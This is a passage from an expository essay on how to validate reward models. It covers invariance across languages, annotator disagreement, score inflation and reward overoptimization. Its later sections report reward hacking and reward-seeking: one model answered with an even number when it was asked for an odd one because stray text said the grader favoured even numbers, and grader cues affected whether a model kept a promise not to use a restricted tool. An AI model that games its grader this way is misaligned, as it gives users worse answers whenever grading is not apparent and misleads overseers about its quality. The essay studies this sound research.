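2. On one part of the data, it fits a logistic curve that turns this difference into the probability that the first answer is the safer one. It fits a second curve for the probability that the first answer is the refusal.
3. On the remaining pairs, it calculates how wrong each prediction was, using the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct result. If the first answer is both the safer one and the refusal, and the curves gave these 80 and 60 percent, the losses are 0.22 and 0.51.
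4. It subtracts the first loss from the second for every pair. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of the positive and negative differences, then shows whether the refusal predictions were reliably worse.

Passing the test is evidence that the score predicts harm better than it predicts refusal. Failing is inconclusive, because the score may be invalid or the sample may be too small. Coston recommends collecting more data first and then reconsidering what the score was trained to predict. If the office runs four such tests, it should use Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

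Coston tried the method on a model that predicts success at law school. The model passed for gender but not for race. Retraining it with a technique designed to remove information about race made its correlations look acceptable, but the formal test still cast doubt on it. In the data, 93 percent of the people were white. Always predicting a 93 percent chance of "white" gives an average loss of only 0.25, while always predicting a 50 percent chance that a student's grades are above the median gives 0.69. Fitting a separate curve for each outcome doesn't remove this difference, so the result for race may be partly due to the imbalance. The random order in step 1 avoids the problem for pairs of answers, because each outcome is then true about half the time.

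Label noise can also distort the result. Experts disagree about harm, whereas anyone can recognize a refusal, so predictions of the experts' choices will tend to have higher loss than predictions of refusals. A sound harmlessness score could fail the test for that reason alone. The office can reduce the noise by using the majority judgement of several experts.

A valid helpfulness score can fail this test on requests for harm. Helpfulness and harmlessness oppose each other there, so the score may predict the harmlessness labels very well in reverse, with higher scores going to less harmless responses. The fitted curve can slope downward and have a low loss, so the score would fail. The developer should therefore test each kind of request separately and check which way each curve slopes.

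## Checking that the score means the same across people, languages and topics

A reward model can separate helpfulness from harmlessness on English questions about tenancy and fail to do so on Polish ones. Even if it ranks answers correctly in both languages, it might give a good English answer 2.0 and an equally good Polish one 2.8. Measurement invariance rules this out. It requires that equally helpful responses get the same distribution of scores, whatever group or context they come from. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* gives Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

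F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the construct, y is one level of the construct, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The definition compares answers of equal quality, so the groups' averages can differ. If the Polish answers in a test set are worse, they should score lower.

Scores can also be comparable in a weaker sense. Suppose a score equals *a* + *b* × helpfulness, plus an error. If only *b* is the same in both languages, which psychologists call metric invariance, a gap of 0.8 between two scores represents the same difference in helpfulness in each language, but a score of 2.0 represents different levels of helpfulness. To use one cutoff for both languages, a developer needs *a* to be the same too.

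Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance in a single test item. Suppose children at two schools understand text equally well, but those at the school with a cricket team do better on a reading test's passage about cricket. That passage partly measures knowledge of cricket. Researchers can check raters in the same way. *Rating the Raters* (2026) checked language models that label hate speech and found that most became less likely to mark comments as hateful when the questions came in reverse order. Choi and colleagues leave differential item functioning in automated judges, and tests in other languages, to future work.

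### When people read "helpful" differently

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. If a tenant writes that she has received an eviction notice and is frightened, the first annotator would choose an answer that explains the law, the second one that reassures her, and the third one that lists what she should do today, even though all three are following the same instruction. A reward model trained on their pooled labels would learn a mixture of the three readings, in proportions that depend on which annotators the developer hired.

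Consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a criterion differently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as informative will pick the explanation of the law today and again next month, even if someone rewords it. Her preference is genuine and stable, but it reflects a different construct from the one the developer meant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for differential item functioning, comparing the factor structure of ratings across groups, or interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria. Their experiments test consistency, so they don't show how common these differences are.

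Annotators can also understand the question in the same way and disagree because they have different values. One may think an assistant should encourage tenants to fight an eviction, while another thinks it should steer them away from a costly dispute. The developer should then represent both views, perhaps with separate scores or a choice for the user, because rewriting the instructions until the disagreement disappears would impose one side's view on everyone. If annotators have instead misread the criterion, the developer should clarify it, for instance by replacing "helpful" with "leaves the tenant better able to solve the problem". Personalizing the score for those annotators would preserve their mistake.

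The housing office could ask the same advisers to relabel some pairs under a narrower question. If most of the disagreement disappears, the advisers probably disagreed because they read the original question differently. The test is imperfect because a narrower question can also stop people from expressing their values. Someone may read "helpful" as supportive because she thinks support matters most. I think a developer has to settle such cases by deciding what the score is for.

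### How much people differ in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the ratings that 1,500 people born in 75 countries gave to 21 language models. The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among US participants, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. The ranking also varied by topic. For example, zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial issues but not in ones with no set theme, and claude-2 did the reverse. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

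Differences in topic don't explain all the disagreement, because people who asked nearly identical questions still differed in their ratings. One such group asked whether God exists and had seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

Participants in the US sample usually chose among four models, and the most popular model was the favorite only 45 percent of the time when it appeared. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, so people share a good deal of taste, but no single model suited most of them. Kirk and colleagues also simulated different groups choosing one model for everyone. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that did better for the US sample as a whole but worse for non-white participants.

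These results are about people, not reward models. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines for what makes a response good, so a low rating could reflect different values, a different idea of "good" or a different way of using the scale, and the results can't show which.

### Adding a group term to the Bradley–Terry model

To test its reward model, the housing office could have professionals translate pairs of English answers into Polish, then collect labels in both languages. Good translations keep the pairs roughly matched for quality. The office shouldn't match them by reward score alone, because the score is what it is testing. It then adds a group term to the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from score gaps:

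P(A beats B) = σ((b + c·G) · (r(A) − r(B)))

G is 0 for English and 1 for Polish. If c reliably differs from zero, the same score gap predicts different choices in the two languages.

Suppose the higher-scoring answer leads by 1.39 in every pair. English labellers choose it 80 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 1.39, so b is 1. Polish labellers choose it 65 percent of the time, which is log-odds of 0.62. The gap between the languages is 0.77 in log-odds, so c is −0.77/1.39, or −0.55. With 200 pairs in each language, treated as independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

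Noisier Polish labels are a more likely explanation. As before, the office can estimate how often a labeller is right (p) from how often two labellers agree. The score and a labeller agree with probability mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), where m is how often the score is right, so the office can then solve for m. The table shows two combinations of p and m that give 65 percent agreement in Polish.

| | English | Polish, noisier labels | Polish, worse score |
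|---|---|---|---|
| Two labellers agree | 82% | 58% | 82% |
| One labeller is right (p) | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Score agrees with a labeller | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Score is right (m) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 68.8% |

If Polish labellers agree with each other only 58 percent of the time, noise explains the whole gap and the office needs better labels. If they agree 82 percent of the time, random noise can't explain the gap.

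The estimate of p still assumes independent errors and equally hard pairs. If the Polish labellers shared a misreading of "helpful", the office would wrongly conclude that the score was at fault. To guard against this, it can have the same bilingual advisers label pairs in both languages, with each adviser seeing only one version of a pair. It can also ask some of them to explain their choices. It should have someone check the translations too, since a clumsy translation can change which answer is better.

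The group term can't detect a shift in the level of all the Polish scores, because such a shift cancels out of every gap.

### Languages and dialects

Such shifts are large in practice. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four automated judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a 1-to-5 scale. Both kinds of evaluator tended to score Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic high and English, French and Italian low. For the reward models, a language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of web pages, so languages with less text online tended to score higher.

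Pairwise accuracy was usually high, often above 90 percent, so it did not reveal the problem. The researchers applied one cutoff, set at the median score, to all the languages. They reported a maximum gap in acceptance rates of 43 percentage points, although the gap in their example is 44. In that example, a reward model accepted 23 percent of English responses to safety prompts and 67 percent of Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy was 93 percent in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly preferred the response that challenged this premise. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

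The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the level of scores for each prompt, and a translated prompt is a new prompt, so ordinary training does little to keep scores from shifting between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to raise its score by switching languages. In their main comparison, they translated both the prompt and the response, so the results don't show whether a Hindi answer to an English question would score higher than an English one.

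The researchers suspect that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain about a text. Scores were higher in languages with more "surprise", meaning that the underlying language model gave the text a lower probability. But the researchers measured total surprise, which also rises when the model splits a text into more tokens, so a preference for length could contribute. Some measures that don't use token probabilities gave results in the same direction. On chat prompts, however, answers with more surprise tended to score lower than others in the same language. In a regression on 36,800 scores per reward model, language still helped predict scores after the researchers controlled for surprise.

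Subtracting a separate offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9 percent on average. An offset corrects a difference in the level, a, but it doesn't correct the differences in spread between languages or the larger shifts in some items. To choose the right offset, the developer must also identify each text's language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a detection tool labelled 44 percent of the prompts as English. Applying the English cutoff to these mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50 to 75 percent.

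Rankings can also be less accurate in some languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models performed worse in other languages than in English, though *CroCo* (2026) found that a newer one outperformed earlier baselines on the multilingual version of RewardBench. *MPO* (2025) found smaller reward gaps on safety data in Bengali and Swahili than in English and Chinese, but it computed these gaps from chat models instead of trained reward models. If a trained reward model had the same fault and people's preferences were equally strong in every language, the office's test would give a positive c, because a small score gap would represent a large difference in people's judgements.

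Unlike a shift in scores between prompts, a penalty for dialect can change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models predicted human preferences 4 percent less accurately on average for African American Language, and they often gave its texts lower scores than their mainstream counterparts. Some of the texts were machine translations, whose errors could explain part of the drop, but others were written by people. Correcting the score wouldn't settle whether an assistant should itself write in African American Language, which its speakers may disagree about.

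### Base models

A reward model's scores can also depend on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten reward models built from either Llama or Gemma on 54 versions of questions such as what the greatest or worst thing ever is. For positive questions, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

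The same difference appeared between reward models trained identically on the same preference data, so it can't come from the labellers' values. It also appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words. A developer who sees two reward models disagree about values should therefore check which language models they were built from before concluding that they represent different people. The study tested only one-word answers, so the effect on full responses could be larger or smaller.

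### Topics of harm

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used the RMB benchmark to rank 19 reward models and automated judges separately on each helpfulness task and each topic of harm. The rankings agreed well across helpfulness tasks, though less so for code and translation. They agreed only weakly across many topics of harm, except for closely related ones such as different sexual offences.

The paper shows these correlations only in charts, but its tables of pairwise accuracy allow a rough check.

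| Categories compared | Rank correlation across 19 models |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming and open questions | 0.94 |
| Code and translation | 0.77 |
| Sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation | 0.93 |
| Specialized advice and sexual content | 0.32 |

(The best-of-n results for helpfulness are unsuitable for this check. They seem to be running totals, since the figure for code equals the overall figure for every model.)

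A single harmlessness score can therefore hide large differences between topics. The reward model Eurus-RM-7B was right on 89.3 percent of pairs about specialized advice, such as medical or legal questions, but on only 48.3 percent of pairs about sexual content, which is about chance. Its overall accuracy of 69.3 percent is about 20 points away from both figures. A developer should report accuracy for each topic and choose a reward model by the topics that matter in its intended use. The housing office, for example, would care more about accuracy on legal advice and privacy than on sexual content.

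Weak correlations don't prove that the reward models are faulty, because the topics may not share one construct. Giving dangerous medical advice and writing erotica may both break a developer's rules, but there is little reason to expect that detecting them takes the same skill. Harmlessness would then be more like an index of separate harms, and someone would have to choose a weight for each harm.

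Some of the disagreement may also be about values. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and people disagree about whether erotic fiction is harmful at all. A model that matches GPT-4's labels on half the pairs may be unable to recognize sexual content, or may apply a more permissive standard to it. Annotators from the groups who will use the system could label a sample of those pairs under a written policy and then say whether they agree with the policy. If the model still matches only half of their labels, it needs better training on that topic. If the annotators reject the policy, more training on the same labels won't help.

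## What happens to validity evidence when a model is trained on the score

Researchers gather most validity evidence on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called an audit distribution. Suppose the housing office's advisers rate 500 answers from its current assistant, and the ratings correlate 0.80 with the reward scores. The office can then take a higher score as a sign of better advice for answers like those 500. If it trains the assistant to raise the score, tenants will get answers from the trained policy, called the policy-induced distribution, which the advisers haven't rated. Whether the correlation holds for these new answers depends on how the policy raised its score.

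Training a model on the score is a case of reactivity, in which measuring something, or acting on the result, changes the thing measured. Education researchers have debated one form, score inflation, for decades.

### Score inflation in schools

In an interview with Education Week (2008), the testing researcher Daniel Koretz described score inflation as improvement on familiar material but not on unfamiliar material. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) quotes a 1951 warning from E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of achievement tests. Lindquist expected that rewards and penalties would lead schools to teach whatever a widely used test measured, which would lower the test's correlation with the broader goal.

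Koretz explains score inflation with two sets of weights. An element's test weight is how much it affects the score, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw. Teachers who move time from untested topics to tested ones raise the score even if their pupils know no more mathematics overall. This reallocation, as Koretz calls it, inflates scores when the neglected topics matter to the conclusion. Coaching exploits incidental features of the test. If a test keeps using right triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5, pupils can memorize the ratio and answer correctly without understanding Pythagoras's theorem.

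Reallocation and coaching both have counterparts in reward models. If the office collected its training questions in July, few would probably be about heating, so the assistant could get worse at heating questions while its average training score rose, much as in reallocation. If the reward model scores answers with bullet points higher, the assistant could learn to use them everywhere, which resembles coaching.

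Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested for score inflation among third-graders in a large, poor urban district in the US. The district used one commercial test, Test C, until 1986, then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's results in grade equivalents, where 3.7 was the national average for the time of year.

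| Test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986, as the official test | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1990, as the official test | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Test C, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Official mathematics results fell to 3.7 when Test B was introduced in 1987, then recovered. But on Test C, the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. Test C's norms were also older and easier. With newer norms, the median school's result was about six months lower on Test C than on Test B. In reading, Test B scores had barely risen since 1987, and the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. This fits the idea that inflation occurs in the gains on the official test.

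The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but used other kinds of questions, some of them open-ended. To allow for the new questions being harder, they used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on one scale. The district's pupils still scored seven months lower on the new test in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

Ho and Polikoff (2025) accept that validity evidence gathered when little depends on a test is inadequate to support its use for accountability. Their chapter, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, appears in the fifth edition of *Educational Measurement*, a standard reference work on testing. But their review also finds that holding schools accountable for results often raises average achievement. One study estimated a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics on a national test that schools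 had little reason to teach to. A rising score can therefore reflect both real improvement and inflation, and separating them requires a second measure.

### Phelps's objections

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps rejects this account of inflation and blames lax security and cheating instead of high stakes. He objects that Koretz and colleagues never named the district or the tests, so nobody can replicate their study, and that they presented it at a conference without peer review. He sees no reason why two tests with different content should give the same result, or why pupils should try as hard on a test that doesn't count. He also doubts that the official test had high stakes, and later wrote that it had none.

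The secrecy is a weakness, but Koretz and colleagues did test the explanation about effort. A few weeks after the official test, they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The results were within one month of the official ones. Pupils should have done worse on the parallel form if they had stopped trying or if teachers had drilled them on leaked questions. Practice from the first sitting could have hidden some of the difference, so this check is good but not conclusive.

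Koretz agrees that the district's teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no tangible sanctions of the kind common now. He argues that pressure is enough to make the stakes high. This dispute hardly matters for reward models, because training directly optimizes the score.

The objection about content depends on what people take a score to mean. A low result on Test C counts against the claim that the district's pupils had become better at mathematics, but not against the narrower claim that they had learned what Test B covers. The researchers' own test is harder to dismiss as covering different content, because they designed it to match Test B.

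Phelps also ran a regression on 20 states and found that, if anything, states with high-stakes testing had less score inflation (p = 0.085). He calls the analysis crude, and the inflated scores came almost entirely from low-stakes tests. His measure of inflation subtracts each state's result on a national test, and he uses that same result as a predictor, so the subtraction itself may produce part of the strong negative relation he finds between achievement and inflation.

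Cheating does inflate scores in some places. Ho and Polikoff cite a study estimating that about 5 percent of Chicago teachers had cheated on state exams. Phelps's evidence gives reason to doubt that high stakes always cause inflation, but it doesn't explain the district's mathematics results.

### Selection when errors are well behaved

Some score inflation occurs even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose a reward score is the true value of a response plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and scores have a standard deviation of 1. If scores correlate 0.80 with true value, then true value accounts for 0.80², or 64 percent, of the variance in scores, and error accounts for the other 36 percent.

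The office samples 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that answer's score is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its true value averages only 0.80 × 1.77 = 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, because each standard deviation of score corresponds on average to 0.80 standard deviations of true value. In the score's own units, 64 percent of the 1.77 gain, or 1.13 points, is real improvement. The other 0.64 points are error that was selected along with it, so the score overstates how good the answer is.

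Selection also makes the score look less accurate. Among the top 10 percent of responses by score, scores have only 0.169 of their original variance. The part of true value that the score can't predict still has a variance of 0.36, with true value also scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The correlation within this group is therefore

0.80 × √0.169 / √(0.64 × 0.169 + 0.36) = 0.48

The score puts about 80 percent of random pairs in the right order, but only about 65 percent of pairs from the top tenth of responses, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Test designers call this effect restriction of range, and it may be one reason Bai and colleagues found their reward models less accurate when both responses had high scores. A drop in accuracy among the best responses doesn't by itself show that a policy has exploited the score.

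Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result in this simple case. The optimal policy shifts the bell curve of scores upward by 1/β without changing its shape, and the KL divergence is then 1/(2β²). The average score therefore rises by √(2 × KL), and the true value by 0.80 times as much. At a KL divergence of 2, the gains are 2.0 and 1.6 standard deviations. At 8, they are 4.0 and 3.2. A plot of true value against the square root of KL divergence is a straight line that never turns down.

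### Rare errors that are very large

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something, such as an official-looking but meaningless reference number, that adds 10 to 1,000 points to its score regardless of its quality. The other answers are scored as before.

If none of the sampled answers has this flaw, the office gets the usual gain. If at least one has it, the office picks the answer with the largest error, whose true value is on average no higher than a random answer's. The chance that none of n answers has the flaw is 0.999ⁿ. The last column is this chance times the usual gain, in standard deviations of true value.

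| Answers sampled | True gain, ordinary errors only | True gain, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 0.00 |

With the flaw, more selection helps at first but eventually reverses the gain. The audit would probably not reveal this, because a sample of 500 answers has a 61 percent chance of containing no flawed answer, in which case the advisers would find the usual correlation of about 0.80.

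Statisticians call an error distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, a value above 6 standard deviations is over a million times rarer than one above 3, but in some heavy-tailed distributions, doubling the size of an error makes it only 8 times rarer. If true value follows a bell curve and errors are heavy-tailed and independent of it, almost every response with an extremely high score has that score because of a large error. As selection for high scores gets stricter, the average true value of the selected responses then falls back toward the average for all responses. The correlation between score and true value on ordinary responses depends mainly on common errors, so it doesn't determine whether this will happen.

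A KL penalty may not prevent a policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward model. With β = 1, ten times the weight in the goldfish example, a flaw that adds 10 points to the score multiplies the odds of a response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At the optimum, the flaw would go from one answer in 1,000 to about 96 percent of answers. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a policy can't learn from a flaw that it never produces. But a flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers will turn up many times in a training run that samples hundreds of thousands.

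### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning research, the score being optimized is called the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to represent is called the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the law's name for a specific pattern, in which optimizing the proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it.

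In an influential 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on a "gold standard" reward that stood in for the truth, then optimized a language model against those reward models. The gold-standard score rose and then fell. The effect was weaker with larger reward models and with more training data. Independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't produce a fall, so the reward models' errors must have had some other structure. However, the experiment measures divergence from a chosen standard and can't show when people would have noticed a decline.

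Karwowski and colleagues studied how common the pattern is and why it happens, using small artificial environments such as grids that an agent moves across and random networks with up to 512 states. For each environment, they picked a true reward and blended it with another random reward to make proxies at different distances from the true one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, which they call common but not universal. The figure depends on how they made the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real reward models.

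Their explanation requires limits on what a policy can do, but not random errors. Suppose the office's reward model scores an answer as 0.8 × accuracy + 0.6 × polish, while tenants benefit only from accuracy. Answers start at zero on both. An answer has limited space, so accuracy + 0.5 × polish can't exceed 1.1.

At first the policy can improve both accuracy and polish, and the fastest way to raise the score takes it to 0.8 units of accuracy and 0.6 units of polish, for a score of 1.0. There it reaches the limit on improving both, and each further unit of polish requires giving up half a unit of accuracy. That trade adds 0.6 to the score for polish and subtracts 0.4 for accuracy, a net gain of 0.2, so the policy keeps making it until no accuracy is left. It ends with 2.2 units of polish and a score of 1.32.

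If polish took up more space, so that accuracy + polish couldn't exceed 1.4, the policy would reach the same point. But from there, giving up polish for accuracy would raise the score, and accuracy would climb to 1.4. The reward model is the same in both cases, and so is everything the office would see before the policy reaches the limit.

Karwowski and colleagues represent the possible behaviors as a solid with many flat faces. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest and turns whenever it reaches a face. Each turn may lead away from the true reward. This is less likely if the angle between the two rewards is small, and more likely late in training.

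They derive a stopping rule from this. A developer who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. In the example, the angle is 37 degrees and its sine is 0.6. The rate drops from 1.0 to 0.18 at the limit, so the rule stops training at an accuracy of 0.8, before the decline. In the second case it would also stop there, giving up 43 percent of the available accuracy. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

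The rule as it stands can't be applied to a chatbot, because it requires tracking how often the policy takes every action in every state. It also needs a bound on the angle, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from expert judgements. That again raises the question of whether those judgements cover the responses that training will produce.

### Selection and reward-seeking

None of these mechanisms requires a policy to represent the reward model or the fact that it is being scored. In best-of-n sampling, the policy doesn't change, and selection alone can fill the office's answers with bullet points or fake reference numbers.

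A policy can also reach high scores by representing what the grader rewards and acting accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking and measured it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

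Højmark and colleagues didn't want to rely on such reasoning, because models can act on information about a grader without mentioning it. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and research papers. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

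grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the other authority wants them

If the rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The comparison needs the opposing authority because a model trained on documents about graders who like comprehensions might write more of them for other reasons. It might infer that users like them too, or the documents might make comprehensions more salient.

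The researchers applied this to several checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. What the documents had taught the model about grading affected whether it kept this promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

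The method was tested on models with known tendencies. In a model that another group had trained to cheat on its tasks, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in a model with a weaker tendency to cheat. This is decent evidence that the gap measures something real. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and the documents described graders for automatically checked tasks, so the results don't show how often a policy trained on a helpfulness score becomes reward-seeking.

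Reward-seeking damages a different part of the validity argument than selection does. Selection weakens the link between a response's score and its quality, which reward-seeking could leave intact. The office might rate 500 answers from the trained policy and find that the high-scoring ones are good, while tenants get worse answers whenever nothing in the conversation suggests grading. In Kane's terms, the scoring inference would hold, but the generalization to other conversations would fail. A more accurate reward model wouldn't solve this, but comparing graded conversations with ones that look ungraded might reveal it.

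### How far the comparison with students goes

Reward models most resemble school tests in being predictable, which makes them easy to exploit. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, points out that test developers reuse questions and standardize formats so that results are comparable from year to year, but this also lets teachers drill pupils on old questions and familiar formats. Neal concludes that schools probably need separate systems for measuring pupils and judging teachers. A frozen reward model is about as predictable as a test can be, so exploiting a weakness that raised the score once will raise it again.

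Neal also distinguishes screening from incentives. Applicants to graduate school learn test-taking tricks, but the test can still rank them correctly if stronger applicants learn the tricks as easily as weaker ones. Teachers who spend lesson time on such tricks give their pupils worse lessons all year. Ranking chatbots by reward score is closer to screening, and the ranking can still be correct if every chatbot pads its answers equally. Training a chatbot on the score is closer to the teachers' case, because the chatbot learns to pad.

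The comparison with school testing is weaker in other respects. Pupils take a test on one day, but what matters is what they can do afterwards, which may take years to see. A reward model scores the same kind of text that users receive, so the office can inspect inflated answers directly. Teachers under pressure also have a general idea of what the test is for, and some refuse to narrow their lessons. Selection depends only on which of the sampled responses scored well, so it can favor strange text that no teacher would think of.

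Effort is another difference between students and policies. A student who doesn't care about a test may do worse than they could, which is why Koretz and colleagues needed the parallel form. A policy that isn't reward-seeking has no such reason to answer differently when it is being scored. A reward-seeking policy is more like a student, since its behavior depends on what it represents about the grading. But Højmark and colleagues' definition covers only how behavior responds to information about the grader, and doesn't require anything like a student's wish to do well.

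### When the human judges are swayed too

Researchers usually check a trained policy by asking people whether its answers improved. But people can have the same weaknesses as the reward model, which learned from people. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often liked broken web links in answers. A policy trained on their preferences could learn to add more of these links, and similar workers could then report that it had improved.

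The selection model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that quality accounts for 50 percent of the variance in scores, most voters' shared taste for confident wording accounts for 14 percent, and other errors account for 36 percent. With enough voters, average votes correlate 0.80 with the score, as in the earlier example. Best-of-16 then raises the votes by 1.13 points, of which 0.88 comes from quality and 0.25 from confident wording. Collecting more votes would not reveal this split.

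*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes policies that exploit surface features, such as length, from ones that exploit the evaluator's biases. It also describes policies that produce convincing but invented reasoning, which gets the same score as sound reasoning if the evaluator can't tell them apart. A human judge who can't check the reasoning would also rate the two equally. During training, human approval could therefore start to fall later than quality does, or not fall at all. Better criteria are the judgments of people with the time and means to check the facts, and outcomes such as whether the tenant's letter arrived before the deadline.

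### What the earlier evidence is still good for

Evidence from an audit still applies after a model is trained on the score, but to a narrower range of responses. How much narrower depends on the kind of evidence.

Findings about how developers built the score still hold fully after a policy is trained on it. If the labelling instructions never mentioned accuracy, or two annotators agreed on only 68 percent of pairs, training changes neither fact. Faults found by editing texts also remain fairly reliable evidence. If padding raises scores on the audited answers, the office has good reason to expect a trained policy to pad. Passed tests are weaker evidence after training than failed ones, because the policy may find a weakness that nobody thought to test. For the same reason, repairing one known bias may only lead the policy to another.

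Correlations and accuracies are the validity evidence that generalizes least to new kinds of responses. Best-of-16 picks among answers that the old assistant could easily have written, so the audit covers similar ones, and advisers can rate a sample of the winners before any tenant sees them. A trained policy may write things that the old assistant almost never would. KL divergence roughly measures how far the policy has moved from the old assistant. At a KL divergence of 1, a typical response from the trained policy is about 3 times as likely as it was under the old assistant. At 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and an audit of 500 old answers probably contains nothing like it.

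The office should therefore state which answers its correlation of 0.80 came from and how strongly it selected among them. If the policy might be reward-seeking, the office must also state the conditions under which the policy wrote the answers, because answers written when grading was apparent are weak evidence about answers written when it wasn't.

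## Checking the score again during training, and after each repair

If padding raises the housing office's reward scores, one repair is to subtract points for length and continue training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair of this kind. The repair shortened a language model's answers, as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate.

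They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results. They subtracted a penalty from every score:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × tokens / 100

The penalty level λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs at each level. Every run took 600 steps on prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, with a KL penalty weight of 0.02. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. At λ = 8, ten extra tokens lower the score by 0.8 points, the gap between the two goldfish poems.

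| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Baseline | Unchanged |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair had worked.

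Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher, so the policy gains from sounding sure. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish all of it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mostly because it was wrong more often but no less sure. The penalty might also have lowered accuracy directly, for instance by making the policy drop words that helped it reach the right answer. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

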